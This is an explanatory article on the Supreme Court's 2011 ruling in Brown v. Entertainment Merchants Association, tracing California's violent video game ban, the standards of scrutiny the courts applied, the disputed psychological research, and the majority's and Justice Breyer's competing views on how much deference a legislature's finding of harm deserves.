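# Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association: disputed science on media harms and what its rejection means for evidence of AI risk

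## What did California ban, and how did the case reach the Supreme Court?

In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a California law that banned selling or renting violent video games to anyone under 18. The law rested on psychological research linking such games to aggression in children, and the justices disagreed about what that research proved and who should judge it. The case therefore raised the question of how sure a legislature must be of a harm before it may limit speech to prevent it. The same question now arises for laws on artificial intelligence (AI), where experts dispute many of the risks that legislators want to reduce and some of the remedies restrict speech.

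### The law

Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger signed Assembly Bill 1179 on 7 October 2005, and it became a new title of the California Civil Code, *Violent Video Games* (2005). Leland Yee, the Assembly member who sponsored it, was a child psychologist. A psychiatric association backed him, arguing that studies consistently linked entertainment content with children's behaviour, as Psychiatric News reported in *Psychiatric Input Contributes To Law Restricting Video Games*. Schwarzenegger said in a statement printed by Government Technology that parents should decide which games suit their children, a reason that did not depend on any study. California defended the law on both grounds until the case ended.

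The legislature wrote formal findings of harm into the bill, and Ronald Whyte, the federal judge who first heard the case, set them out in his ruling (Whyte (2007), in *Video Software Dealers Association et al v. Schwarzenegger et al*). According to these findings, exposure to violence in video games makes minors more likely to feel aggressive, to show less activity in the frontal lobes of the brain, and to behave violently or antisocially, and prolonged exposure causes psychological harm even to minors who commit no violence. Lawyers call general claims like these legislative facts, meaning facts about the world on which a law rests, as opposed to facts about the parties to a case. It takes research to establish whether violent games harm 15-year-olds in general, whereas a receipt can settle whether a shop sold a particular game to a particular 15-year-old.

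The ban covered games in which a player's options include "killing, maiming, dismembering, or sexually assaulting an image of a human being", but only if the game met three conditions. A reasonable person, considering the game as a whole, would have to find that it appeals to a "deviant or morbid interest" of minors. The game had to be patently offensive by the community's standards of what is suitable for minors. And the violence had to make the game as a whole lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value for minors.

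The drafters took this three-part test from obscenity law. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene if it appeals to a prurient interest, depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way and lacks serious value. California substituted violence for sex and added "for minors", hoping for the lenient review that the Supreme Court had given a ban on selling sexual magazines to minors in *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968). A second definition covered games that let the player inflict injury in an "especially heinous, cruel, or depraved" manner. The state conceded on appeal that that definition was unconstitutional because it made no exception for games with some redeeming value, so only the three-part definition reached the Supreme Court.

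Every violent game on sale in California had to carry a white "18", at least two inches by two inches, on the front of the package. The sales ban applied to games that bore the label, and a seller had a defence if the manufacturer had left it off or if the buyer had shown convincing proof of age. Anyone who broke the law, other than an ordinary sales clerk, was liable for up to $1,000. The law exempted a minor's parent, grandparent, aunt, uncle or legal guardian. Read literally, the exemption applied when one of them sold or rented the game to the minor. The two sides disagreed about whether a shop could sell to a minor who came in with a parent, but nothing in the law stopped an adult from buying a game and giving it to a minor.

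### From the district court to the Supreme Court

Two trade groups, the Video Software Dealers Association and the Entertainment Software Association, sued on 17 October 2005, ten days after the signing. Judge Whyte temporarily blocked enforcement with a preliminary injunction before the law's starting date of 1 January 2006. He made the injunction permanent on 6 August 2007, so the law never took effect.

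Whyte decided the case by summary judgment, which lets a judge rule without a trial when the parties agree on the facts that matter. Both sides had told him that they did, although the case is remembered for its disputed science. When Common Sense Media, an advocacy group, offered statements from six experts, he struck them out because the group was not a party and its experts had not gone through the disclosure required of a party's experts. The judges therefore relied on written material: several hundred pages of studies, legal analyses and position papers from the legislature's files, and testimony that Craig Anderson, the psychologist whose work was central to the state's argument, had given in a similar case in Illinois. Whyte had some sympathy with the legislature and thought that shielding minors from senseless violence was perhaps more important than shielding them from obscenity.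 But he found that courts had rejected every comparable restriction, either because violence is not obscenity or because nobody had adequately shown the link to aggression.

California appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. On 20 February 2009 a panel of three judges unanimously upheld Whyte's ruling, as JURIST reported in *Ninth Circuit rules ban on video game sales to minors unconstitutional* (2009). The legislature had said the law was meant to prevent violent behaviour and psychological or neurological harm to the player, but in court the state relied only on the harm to the player, according to Judge Consuelo Callahan's opinion (Callahan (2009), in *Video Software Dealers Association v. Schwarzenegger*). This weakened the state's evidence, because research on whether players become aggressive towards other people then counted for less. Callahan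 discounted one of the state's main studies partly for that reason. She also held the "18" label unconstitutional, because it would have forced sellers to display the state's controversial opinion of a game, and the state can require them to display only facts.

The Supreme Court agreed in 2010 to review the case, heard argument on 2 November 2010 and ruled on 27 June 2011. By then both names in the case title had changed, because Edmund G. Brown Jr. had succeeded Schwarzenegger as governor and the dealers' association had become the Entertainment Merchants Association (2009), as its filing explained. Micheli (2026), in *Violent Video Games*, still lists the law's provisions as part of the Civil Code, since an injunction stops officials from enforcing a law but does not remove it from the code.

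### Protected speech and the three levels of scrutiny

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". California accepted that video games count as speech. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, agreed because games, like books and films, communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and music.

A few kinds of speech have historically fallen outside this protection, including obscenity, "fighting words" and incitement, which means speech that aims at imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. Congress had made it a crime to create, sell or possess certain depictions of animal cruelty. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), decided the year before *Brown*, the federal government argued in defence of that law that courts could remove a category of speech from protection by weighing its value against its social costs. The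 Court called that idea "startling and dangerous". A legislature that finds some speech too harmful to tolerate can create a new exception only by showing that the restriction belongs to a long tradition, even one that courts have not yet recognised.

Scalia held that *Stevens* controlled the California case. Americans had a tradition of restricting obscenity, which covers only sexual material, but none of keeping depictions of violence from children. The First Amendment therefore protected violent games, however strong the scientific evidence of harm was. That evidence could only help to justify restricting them, and how much justification a court demands depends on the kind of law.

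A content-based law restricts speech because of its subject, message or ideas. California's law was content-based because whether a shop could sell a game to a minor depended on what the game depicted. Most such laws face strict scrutiny, under which the government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly drawn to do so. Scalia wrote that the state must identify an "actual problem" and that restricting speech must be actually necessary to solve it. A content-neutral law, such as a limit on the volume of loudspeakers at night, burdens speech for reasons unrelated to its content. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to these laws, which must serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The most lenient test, rational basis review, requires only that the legislature's judgment not be irrational. The Court used it in *Ginsberg*,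 having treated the magazines as obscene for minors. The same studies can therefore be enough to uphold a law under one test but not under another.

The industry challenged the law as written (a facial challenge) rather than its use against a particular person (an as-applied challenge). A facial challenger must ordinarily show that the law would not be valid in any circumstances. In free speech cases, it can be enough to show that a substantial number of the law's applications are unconstitutional, judged against its plainly legitimate ones. Because the industry sued before any shop had paid a fine, the courts had no actual sale, game or child to examine, and the argument focused on what violent games do to minors in general.

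### The votes

The Court struck down the law 7–2, but the seven justices did not agree on why. Scalia wrote the majority opinion, joined by Anthony Kennedy, Ruth Bader Ginsburg, Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan. They applied strict scrutiny and found, among other failings, that the studies did not prove that violent games cause minors to act aggressively.

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, concurred only in the judgment, accepting the result but not the majority's reasoning. He would have struck the law down for vagueness, since people must be able to tell what a law forbids. He argued that obscenity laws can refer to community standards because long experience with them has produced generally accepted norms about sex. In his view, no comparable norms exist for violence, which is common even in children's stories, and California had made the problem worse by treating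 small children and 17-year-olds alike. Alito took no position on whether a better-drafted law could survive. He objected to the majority's confidence that a new technology was much like older ones, and he warned that the majority opinion might be read to require evidence "that may not be realistically obtainable".

Justice Clarence Thomas dissented on historical grounds, without relying on the science. He argued that parents at the founding had such authority over their children that "the freedom of speech" included no right to speak to minors without going through their parents. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting separately, applied a strict standard, as the majority had, but thought California's evidence met it. The vote against the law was seven to two, but the justices divided five to one on whether the research could justify it, and the other three did not answer that question.

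### The terms of the research

California relied in part on a 2004 study in which Douglas Gentile and colleagues surveyed eighth and ninth graders. They found that students exposed to more video game violence were more hostile and reported more arguments and fights. This is a correlation, meaning that the two rise and fall together, and it doesn't establish the cause. Violent games might make students hostile, or hostile students might prefer violent games. Callahan pointed out that the researchers themselves acknowledged this uncertainty. Something else, such as a lack of supervision at home, might also lead to both.

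A randomised experiment deals with this by assigning the games by chance. Researchers could toss a coin to decide whether each pupil plays a violent or a non-violent game, then measure how aggressively each group behaves. With enough pupils, the two groups should start out about equally hostile, so a clear difference afterwards probably comes from the game. But such experiments are usually short and take place in a laboratory, where researchers have to measure a substitute for real fighting.

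A longitudinal study follows the same pupils over time. Researchers might record gaming and fighting in September and again in June, then check whether pupils who played heavily in September had become more aggressive by June than their earlier behaviour would predict. This helps establish which came first, although an unmeasured influence, such as trouble at home, could still explain the result.

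A meta-analysis statistically combines the results of many studies to estimate the size of an effect. The estimate is more precise than that of any single study, but if most of the studies share a flaw, pooling them will not remove it.

Effect size measures how strongly two things are related, or how much a treatment changes an outcome. In an experiment, researchers often calculate it by dividing the difference between the two groups' averages by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals' scores spread around the average. If pupils who played the violent game average 5.5 on an aggression scale, the others average 5.0 and the standard deviation is 2.5, the effect size is 0.5 ÷ 2.5 = 0.2. Surveys like Gentile's usually use the correlation coefficient, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Its square gives the share of the variation in one thing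 that is associated with variation in the other, so if *r* were 0.2, differences in gaming would account statistically for 4 per cent of the variation in aggression. An effect of that size is small, even if a large enough study establishes it almost beyond doubt.

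## Why did the majority find the studies insufficient?

California conceded in the Supreme Court that it could not show a direct causal link between violent games and harm to minors, but argued that it did not need to. In *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* (1994), a case about cable television, the Court had told judges to give weight to a legislature's predictive judgments about harm, even when proof is incomplete. California said that its legislature had made such a judgment about games based on competing psychological studies.

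Scalia set *Turner* aside because it "applied intermediate scrutiny to a content-neutral regulation", whereas California's law restricted games because of their content. The Court held that the state therefore had a much higher burden and that, because it "bears the risk of uncertainty", "ambiguous proof will not suffice". In the rest of Part III of his opinion, Scalia applied this rule to California's two claimed aims for the law, protecting children from harm and helping their parents.

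### The burden of proof

When the evidence could go either way, the side that bears the risk of uncertainty loses. A judge who thinks violent games are as likely as not to harm children would strike down the law if the state had to prove the harm, but uphold it if the state were entitled to deference. Scalia took the rule that the government bears this risk from *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group, Inc.* (2000), in which the Court struck down a federal restriction on sexually explicit cable channels.

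Cable companies scrambled those channels for households that had not paid for them, but pictures or sound sometimes came through. In 1996 Congress required operators to scramble the channels completely or to show them only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Most operators chose the night hours, so for two-thirds of the day even adults who had paid could not watch. The same act also entitled any household to have a channel blocked for free, but few had asked. The government had to show that households had not asked because blocking did not work. The trial court found the evidence equally consistent with another explanation, that stray images were a much smaller problem than the government had supposed. The Supreme Court held that in that situation "the tie goes to free expression".

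In *Playboy*, the doubt was about how often children saw the images and whether blocking would prevent it. The trial court had accepted that the government had a compelling interest in shielding children. In *Brown*, Scalia applied the same burden to a scientific dispute about cause and effect, which is much harder to settle than how often images appear on a screen. He had dissented in *Playboy*, writing his own opinion and joining Breyer's.

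In *Playboy*, the Court said that the government need not compile a 10,000-page record in every case but must offer "more than anecdote and supposition", a passage Callahan quoted when the California case was in the Ninth Circuit. The majority in *Brown* did not say how much more evidence was needed. Smith and Fallow (2011), who had represented the games industry in the case, took *Brown* to mean that the facts justifying such a law must be "very clearly proved".

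### The objections to the evidence

Scalia objected that the studies by Anderson and a few other psychologists showed correlation, not causation, and that their methods had flaws the researchers admitted. He also objected that the effects were small and that other media had the same effects.

Scalia took the points about correlation and method from Callahan's opinion. She had written that "nearly all of the research is based on correlation, not evidence of causation", and that most of the studies had significant, admitted flaws in method. Her sentence ended "as they relate to the State's claimed interest", which Scalia left out. In her court, that interest was limited to preventing harm to the player. Scalia used her sentence to support a different conclusion, that the studies "do not prove that violent video games cause minors to act aggressively".

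Callahan's description fits most of the individual studies she discussed. Gentile's survey was correlational, and so was a study by Jeanne Funk and colleagues on whether violence in games and other media dulls children's reactions to violence. The Funk paper includes a warning that "causality was not studied". The state offered a two-page press release from Indiana University as evidence for the claim about the brain's frontal lobes. One of the scientists behind that research had already conceded, in a case about an Illinois law, that his studies showed only a correlation.

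"Nearly all" is doubtful as a description of the whole field, because some of the research was experimental, including one of Scalia's own examples. He wrote that the studies showed at best "some correlation" between violent entertainment and effects such as children making louder noises just after a violent game than after a non-violent one. That comparison is an experiment, and it can show causation if researchers assign the games at random.

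The experiments were weak evidence because the behaviour they measured, making a loud noise in a laboratory, is very different from fighting. The surveys asked pupils about real fights but could show only correlation. California therefore had evidence of causation only for trivial behaviour. That limitation supports the majority's conclusion better than the sentence about correlation does.

The admitted flaws came largely from Anderson's 2004 meta-analysis, which the state treated as its main evidence. Anderson reported that exposure to violent games was significantly linked to aggressive behaviour, thoughts and feelings, but he also wrote that there were too few studies to test how their methods affected the results, and that the lack of longitudinal studies left a "glaring empirical gap". Callahan thought the most important problem was Anderson's treatment of age. Anderson had planned to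 compare participants under 18 with older ones but dropped the comparison, partly because the samples were too small and partly because there was a hint that the effect on behaviour was slightly larger in the older group. A state that wants to restrict sales only to minors needs some reason to think minors are at particular risk, or at least that results from adults apply to them.

As an example of a tiny effect, Scalia cited a study in which children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". He wrote in footnote 7 that anyone could have predicted this, and that preventing it is not a compelling state interest. His dismissal is a little unfair, because psychologists use such tests as a sign of what is on a person's mind, and California was not trying to prevent the word choice itself. But California still had to link that sign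 to a harm that mattered, and its evidence did not. Scalia did not consider whether an effect that is small on average might cause serious harm across millions of players.

The last objection came from Anderson's own testimony in Illinois. Testifying in person at the trial in *Entertainment Software Ass'n v. Blagojevich* (Kennelly, 2005), he said that the effect sizes for violent games were "about the same" as those for violence on television. He acknowledged the same effects when children watched Bugs Bunny or Road Runner cartoons, when they played *Sonic the Hedgehog*, a game rated suitable for everyone, and even when they saw a picture of a gun. Scalia therefore argued that even if Anderson was right that games have some effect on aggressive feelings, the effect was small and no different from that of other media California had not restricted.

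### The rulings before *Brown*

Scalia wrote that these studies had been rejected by "every court to consider them". He listed seven cases from 2000 to 2009 that challenged city, county and state restrictions on violent games. The challengers won all seven, but the judges had disagreed about the evidence more than his sentence suggests.

*American Amusement Machine Association v. Kendrick* (Posner 2001) is the earliest decision on the list and has the most developed reasoning. Indianapolis had barred arcades from letting unaccompanied minors play graphically violent games. The trial judge, David Hamilton, upheld the ordinance because two studies by Anderson and Karen Dill gave the city "a reasonable basis" for believing that the ordinance would protect children. Richard Posner, writing for the federal appeals court in Chicago, reversed him because the city's reasons had to be "compelling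 and not merely plausible". Stone (2007), in *Sex, Violence, and the First Amendment*, called Posner's opinion the "definitive judicial opinion" against censoring violent games.

Posner began with the reason that a city needs evidence at all. The law of obscenity does not require proof of harm, because it punishes material for being offensive. Indianapolis defended its ordinance on the ground that violent games lead to violence, so it had to show that they do. He then went through what the two studies lacked:

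- Nothing indicated that the games Anderson and Dill had used resembled the games in Indianapolis arcades.
- The studies did not find that a game had ever caused anyone to commit a violent act, as opposed to feeling aggressive, or that games had raised the level of violence anywhere.
- They did not show that a player's control over the action was what produced the aggressive feelings. The city therefore had no evidence that games were worse than violent films.

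Posner found the city's claim implausible as a matter of common sense, but he added that common sense is sometimes another word for prejudice and that social science could overcome it. He thought a narrower ordinance might survive if it covered games that simulated real death convincingly, or games with no story. He also imagined the city arguing that it had to start somewhere and would restrict films later if it could. "Experimentation should indeed not be discouraged", he wrote, but the city had not made that argument. In *Brown*, Scalia quoted Posner's opinion for its point that all good literature is interactive, but he was much less willing to let a legislature deal with one medium at a time.

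*Interactive Digital Software Association v. St. Louis County* (Arnold, 2003) struck down a county ordinance that kept graphically violent games from minors without a parent's consent. The county's psychologist testified that in his recent study violent games led to aggressive behaviour "in the immediate situation", and a high school principal testified although he had no information about any psychological harm. The county also offered a small number of studies, which Judge Morris Arnold found ambiguous, inconclusive or irrelevant, in some cases because the subjects were adults. He required "empirical support" for the belief that games cause psychological harm to minors, whereas the trial judge had relied on what society in general believes about violence and children.

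Five years later the same appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, turned this into a far stricter test. *Entertainment Software Association v. Swanson* (Wollman, 2008) concerned a Minnesota law that fined minors up to $25 for buying or renting games rated for older players. Minnesota had submitted Anderson's meta-analysis and a joint statement in which six medical and public health organisations said that more than 1,000 studies pointed "overwhelmingly" to a causal connection between media violence and aggression in some children. Judge Roger Wollman found that this evidence gave "substantial support" to the claim that violent games harm minors psychologically, but he struck the law down because he read Arnold's ruling as requiring "incontrovertible proof" of causation. He wrote that so high a standard might reflect "a refined estrangement from reality", but that he had to apply it. Arnold had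 not used the word "incontrovertible" or anything close to it. Scalia included the Minnesota case in his list without mentioning that the appeals court had found the evidence substantial.

In the California case, Callahan used a more forgiving standard than either Wollman or Scalia. She accepted that *Turner* required some deference to the legislature and asked whether it had drawn reasonable inferences from substantial evidence, without requiring scientific certainty. California still lost because she found that nothing in the research suggested a causal link between games and psychological or neurological harm. She did not decide whether the same studies would have been enough, under that standard, to show that games make children aggressive.

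Appeals judges had thus asked for "compelling" grounds, "empirical support", "incontrovertible proof" and reasonable inferences from substantial evidence, in cases about very similar laws and much the same research. The Supreme Court did not choose among these phrases in *Brown*. Scalia referred in footnote 8 to "the degree of certitude that strict scrutiny requires", but did not specify the degree. Calvert, Bunker and Bissell, who examined the ruling's implications for future uses of social science, concluded that the majority had set the bar "exceedingly high", and perhaps too high.

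### Replies to Alito and Breyer

The majority answered the other justices in footnote 8. Alito had accused the majority of ignoring how new and fast-changing the technology was. Scalia replied that the studies were about that technology and had failed to show that the restriction was justified. He also denied having said that violent games were harmless. Perhaps they were a problem, he wrote, and perhaps none of the justices would let their own children play them. But he said government may not restrict speech to address other problems that he thought might be more serious, such as the encouragement of antisemitism and the spread of political ideas hostile to the Constitution.

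Scalia objected that most of the studies Breyer had gathered himself were outside the record, the evidence the parties had put before the courts. His more basic objection was that California had failed the test because Breyer and Alito were themselves unsure. Breyer admitted that he could not say whether the studies on his side were right, and Alito wrote that he was not "sure" whether games differed from other media in a way that mattered. Under Scalia's rule, a justice who is undecided about the science must vote against the law. That makes it difficult to regulate the content of a new medium early, when researchers have had little time to study it.

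Scalia also placed the law in a long series of alarms about what children read and watch. In the nineteenth century people blamed cheap crime novels for juvenile delinquency. In 1909 *The New York Times* reported that the police considered moving pictures a worse influence than the novels. The Supreme Court allowed broad censorship of films in 1915 because they could be "used for evil", and reversed course only in 1952. Radio dramas and then comic books also caused alarm. Fredric Wertham, a psychiatrist, told a Senate committee that no home was secure while the crime comics industry existed, and he thought even Superman harmed children's ethical development. New York's legislature passed a ban on selling certain comics to minors, but Governor Thomas Dewey vetoed it as unconstitutional.

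In Part II of the opinion, this history supports the legal point that Americans have no tradition of keeping violent stories from children. It is weak evidence about games. Scalia recounted that earlier campaigns had failed, or had succeeded only for a time, but he cited no research showing that the campaigners were wrong about the harm. Even if they were, a false alarm about comics would not prove that an alarm about games was also false. The history does give a reason to look closely at the evidence when people make a familiar claim about a new medium.

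### The objections that did not depend on proof of harm

Proof that violent games cause minors to act aggressively "would at least be a beginning", Scalia wrote. The law had other defects, and he called one of them "alone enough to defeat it".

That defect was underinclusiveness, meaning that the law left untouched other sources of the harm it claimed to address. California restricted violent games but not cartoons, games rated for young children or pictures of guns, although its own expert had found the same effects from all of them. Scalia wrote that such a gap raises doubt about whether the state is really pursuing the interest it claims or is singling out a speaker it dislikes. He saw that danger in Alito's descriptions of games in which players dismember their victims or carry out ethnic cleansing. Scalia thought the descriptions made readers want to ban the games out of disgust at their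 ideas, whatever the games' effects on children.

This objection still depended partly on the science, specifically Anderson's testimony that the effects of games and television were about the same. If researchers had shown that games were far more harmful than television, California would have had a reason to regulate games first.

The exemption for relatives was harder to defend. It let a child have any violent game if one relative agreed, and nobody had to check that the adult was a relative. "That is not how one addresses a serious social problem", Scalia wrote. He added that the exemption made it irrelevant whether games differ in kind from other violent entertainment, so research comparing the two could not have answered the objection. But the objection applies only to the aim of preventing harm. If the aim is to let parents decide, it makes sense for the law to let them say yes.

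California also argued that the law supported parents' authority. Scalia doubted that a state may punish shops for selling protected speech to children just in case their parents object, and Arnold had already refused in 2003 to let a government "silence protected speech by wrapping itself in the cloak of parental authority". Scalia's main point, though, was that parents already had help. The Entertainment Software Rating Board, which the industry set up, rated games by age, from "Early Childhood" to "Adults Only", and the dealers' association encouraged shops not to sell games rated M, for players of 17 and over, to minors without a parent's consent. In 2009 the Federal Trade Commission found that the games industry did better than the film and music industries at keeping mature-rated products from children.

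Breyer pointed to the commission's finding that about 20 per cent of those under 17 could still buy M-rated games. Scalia compared this with alcohol. A 2005 study had found that about 18 per cent of retailers sold it to underage buyers, although the law forbids it. He wrote that government has no compelling interest in "each marginal percentage point by which its goals are advanced". Callahan had similarly asked whether less restrictive means could achieve the law's other aim, preventing harm to the player. She suggested improved ratings, a campaign to educate parents and retailers about them, and parental controls on consoles. The state had argued that its $1,000 penalty was the most effective method, but under the rule in *Playboy* it had to prove that the alternatives would be ineffective.

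The law was also overinclusive as a way of helping parents, because it restricted more speech than that purpose required. It stopped children from buying games even when their parents did not mind, and so enforced "what the State thinks parents ought to want". California could not justify this by citing the law's other aim, because Scalia held that a law too broad for one purpose and too narrow for another fails on both counts.

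Better studies might not have saved the law. Evidence that games cause real aggression, and more of it than television does, would have answered most of Scalia's objections to the science and his complaint that California left cartoons unrestricted. But the law would still have let relatives give children the games. Removing that exemption would have made the law look more like a serious attempt to prevent harm, but it would also have taken the decision away from the parents the state said it wanted to help.

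## Why would Justice Breyer have deferred to the legislature?

In his dissent, Breyer agreed with the majority that the First Amendment protects video games, that California's law had to pass a strict test, and that experts disputed the research. He still found the law constitutional. He thought that it restricted speech only slightly and that professional bodies with expertise he lacked had found a significant risk to children. In those circumstances, he argued, a court should accept an elected legislature's finding of harm.

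### Weighing the burden against the benefit

Breyer refused to apply strict scrutiny "mechanically". He would ask how badly a law injures speech, how important its aim is, how far it advances that aim and whether a milder measure would work as well. The law fails if the harm to speech is "out of proportion to the benefits". He had proposed the same test in his *Playboy* dissent, which Scalia joined. Under this test, a state that restricts speech only a little can rely on evidence that would not justify a broader ban. The majority's rule that "ambiguous proof will not suffice" applies however small the restriction.

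Breyer thought the burden on speech was modest. The law only stopped minors from buying, on their own, the kind of game that the industry itself said it wanted to keep from people under 17. Adults could still buy these games, and children could still play them or get them with a parent's help. Because the industry had challenged the law as written, Breyer concentrated on what he saw as its main use, sales of highly realistic violent games to those under 17. He would have left 17-year-olds to challenge the law in separate cases. He also did not think that upholding the law would endanger films or books, because playing such a game involves physical activity and is "a virtual form of target practice".

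Moshirnia (2011), a law graduate who had worked on educational games, disputed both points in *A Tale of Two Breyers* the day after the ruling. He noted that the law was not limited to consoles that players control by moving their bodies. He also argued that it burdened adults and game makers, because shops would have to check identification and some might refuse to stock games marked "18" to avoid the trouble. That was a prediction too, and the industry's own rating system gives some reason to doubt it. By 2009 shops were turning away about 80 per cent of the under-17s who tried to buy M-rated games and were still selling the games, although a possible $1,000 fine might have made them more cautious.

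The majority considered that rating system a good enough alternative to the law. Breyer answered that in 2004, the year before the law passed, the Federal Trade Commission had found that nearly 70 per cent of unaccompanied 13- to 16-year-olds could buy M-rated games. The figure had fallen sharply by 2009, but at one large chain it was still almost half. Breyer expected the industry to become less careful once the Court had removed the threat of regulation. Alito shared this worry and pointed out that the industry had created the system in response to such a threat. Parental controls on consoles did not reassure Breyer either, because one YouTube guide to getting round them had more than 47,000 views.

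### The evidence of harm

Breyer thought California had two compelling interests, helping parents and protecting children's well-being. On the first, he cited a Census Bureau report that 5.3 million school-age children of working parents were regularly at home alone. On the second, he began by arguing that games build habits through repetition and reward, which is why the armed forces use them in training. He thought a game that rewards violence could teach a child to be violent.

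He then cited several kinds of studies. Four longitudinal studies linked greater exposure to violent games with later increases in aggression. In laboratory experiments, people randomly assigned to play violent games showed more signs of aggression. Surveys found a correlation, and a brain-imaging study found patterns of activity associated with aggressive thinking. In a 2010 meta-analysis, Anderson and colleagues called violent games "a causal risk factor for long-term harmful outcomes".

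The range of designs makes this a stronger case than the one Scalia described, because each design makes up for some of another's weaknesses. The experiments can show causation, and the longitudinal studies cover behaviour outside the laboratory. But Breyer overstated the longitudinal studies when he wrote that they had found exposure "causes" aggression, since an unmeasured influence could still explain their results. Social scientists who supported the industry also told the Court that the few longitudinal studies had measured children only twice, over short periods.

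All four longitudinal studies appeared in 2008 or 2009. By the time the Supreme Court ruled, researchers had begun to fill the "glaring empirical gap" that Anderson had admitted in 2004. But Schwarzenegger signed the law in 2005 and Whyte ruled on it in 2007, so some of the best evidence for the law had not been published when the legislature and the trial judge considered it.

Breyer also had evidence that games are worse than television. The majority doubted this because Anderson had testified in 2005 that the effects were "about the same". A 2008 experiment found that children became more aggressive after playing a violent game than after watching one being played, and a 2007 book by Anderson and two colleagues reported three studies in which games had greater effects than television. The majority was therefore relying on an opinion that Anderson's own later work had put in doubt.

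### The professional bodies

Breyer conceded that all these studies had critics and that some had produced studies with different results. He wrote that he, like most judges, lacked "the social science expertise to say definitively who is right". He therefore relied on three statements by associations of doctors and psychologists, whose members had that expertise.

In 2000 the American Medical Association and five national associations, representing paediatricians, family doctors, psychologists, psychiatrists and child psychiatrists, issued the joint statement on media violence that Minnesota later used to defend its own law. Their claim about more than 1,000 studies concerned media violence in general. They acknowledged that researchers had studied games less, but said preliminary studies indicated that the impact of violent interactive entertainment "may be significantly more severe" than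 that of television, films or music.

In a 2005 resolution on games and interactive media, the American Psychological Association said that a comprehensive analysis of the research suggested that violent games increase aggressive behaviour, aggressive thoughts, angry feelings and physical arousal, and make players less helpful. It also said that practising violent acts and being rewarded for them "may be more conducive" to aggression than watching violence passively. In 2009 the American Academy of Pediatrics cited longitudinal studies in which heavy exposure had increased physical aggression "in as little as 3 months", and others that had found similar effects over two years. The academy thought that the effects of on-screen violence that a child initiates "may be even more profound" than those of television.

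The associations were confident that violent games increase aggression, but they were more cautious when comparing games with other media, using the word "may" in all three statements. Breyer summarized their position more firmly, writing that they had found a significant risk that games, compared with more passive media, "are particularly likely to cause children harm". He needed that comparison to explain why California could restrict games without restricting television.

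The statements also added no new data. The associations had reviewed much the same research that the judges were arguing about, and they contributed their judgment of it. The American Psychological Association has since revised its position. Still, Breyer had a reason to prefer an association's reading of the studies to his own. The majority did not explain why five judges were better placed than six medical and psychological organisations to assess psychological research.

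### The two appendices

At the end of his dissent, Breyer listed the articles he had found on whether violent games cause psychological harm. The Supreme Court's library had searched PsycINFO, PubMed and three other database services for articles that combined a word such as "video" or "computer" with "game" and a term for a possible effect, such as aggression, hostility, arousal, empathy or helping. After irrelevant articles were removed based on their titles or abstracts, Breyer sorted the rest into Appendix A, for those that support the hypothesis that violent games are harmful, and Appendix B, for those that reject it or do not support it. He did not explain how he chose the appendix for each article.

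| | Appendix A: supports harm | Appendix B: does not support or rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Articles listed | 115 | 34 |
| Dated 2005 or earlier | 53 | 13 |
| Dated 2006 or later | 62 | 21 |
| Most frequent first author | Craig Anderson (11) | Christopher Ferguson (12) |

Articles supporting harm outnumber the others by more than three to one, but the count is weak evidence. A large study that followed children for years counts the same as a small experiment or an essay by Ferguson in the magazine *Skeptical Inquirer*. Many of the articles also depend on one another. Appendix A includes Anderson's 2010 meta-analysis, an approving comment on it, and a reply to its critics, while Appendix B includes the criticism, by Ferguson and a co-author. This one dispute adds three articles to one side and one to the other. The meta-analyses also combine results from other studies, so the lists can count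 the same findings twice.

The two lists left no obvious place for a study with mixed results, such as one that found an effect on thoughts but not on behaviour. If journals prefer to publish studies that find an effect, the published articles will lean towards finding harm even if the effect is small or absent. Ferguson argues in one of his papers in Appendix B that this has happened in research on violent games.

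Breyer claimed only that the lists showed "substantial (though controverted) evidence" for what the professional associations had concluded. He said that many of the articles had been available to the legislature or to the parties. But more than half of the articles in Appendix A were published after the law was signed, and Scalia objected that the vast majority of the research was outside the record. The objection matters because each side can challenge evidence in the record before a court relies on it. Whyte had excluded Common Sense Media's experts for that reason, and the industry had no chance to answer Breyer's lists.

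On the other hand, judges often read beyond the record when a case depends on general facts about the world, and Alito did his own research on the content of violent games. Breyer's effort was still unusual. Post's *Sex, Lies, and Videogames* recalls that the journalist Linda Greenhouse gave his dissent an award for the "most unusual judicial performance" of the term.

### Deference under a strict test

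Breyer asked whether the legislature had good grounds to believe that the games were harmful, and a judge can find that it did without knowing whether the belief was true. Scalia, writing for the majority, thought Breyer's admission that he could not say who was right about the harm was enough to decide the case against California. That follows only if the court itself must be convinced of the harm, which was the point in dispute.

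The precedents Breyer cited gave weak support for deference. He cited *Turner* but acknowledged that the Court had applied only intermediate scrutiny there. He also cited *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Court deferred to the government's national security judgments and upheld a ban on teaching terrorist groups how to settle disputes peacefully. Breyer had dissented in *Holder*, criticising the majority for applying strict scrutiny in name only, and Moshirnia could not see how he could then defer to California a year later.

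Breyer did not explain why he deferred to the legislature in *Brown* but not in *Holder*. His proportionality test suggests a reason: the law in *Holder* stopped adults from teaching peaceful methods, whereas California's law only required a child to involve a parent. That would justify different results, but it does not make *Holder* a good precedent for Breyer, who had rejected the Court's deference in that case.

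*Social Science, Media Effects & The Supreme Court* (Calvert, Bunker and Bissell, 2012) connects Breyer's dissent to his earlier opinions. In *Beard v. Banks* (2006), a case about prisoners' access to reading material, he had distinguished disputed facts from disputed matters of professional judgment and said that courts must defer to prison officials on matters of judgment. The paper argues that in *Brown* he deferred to social scientists, professional organisations and California's lawmakers. But whether violent games make children aggressive is a disputed fact, so the distinction in *Beard* does not obviously support his deference in *Brown*.

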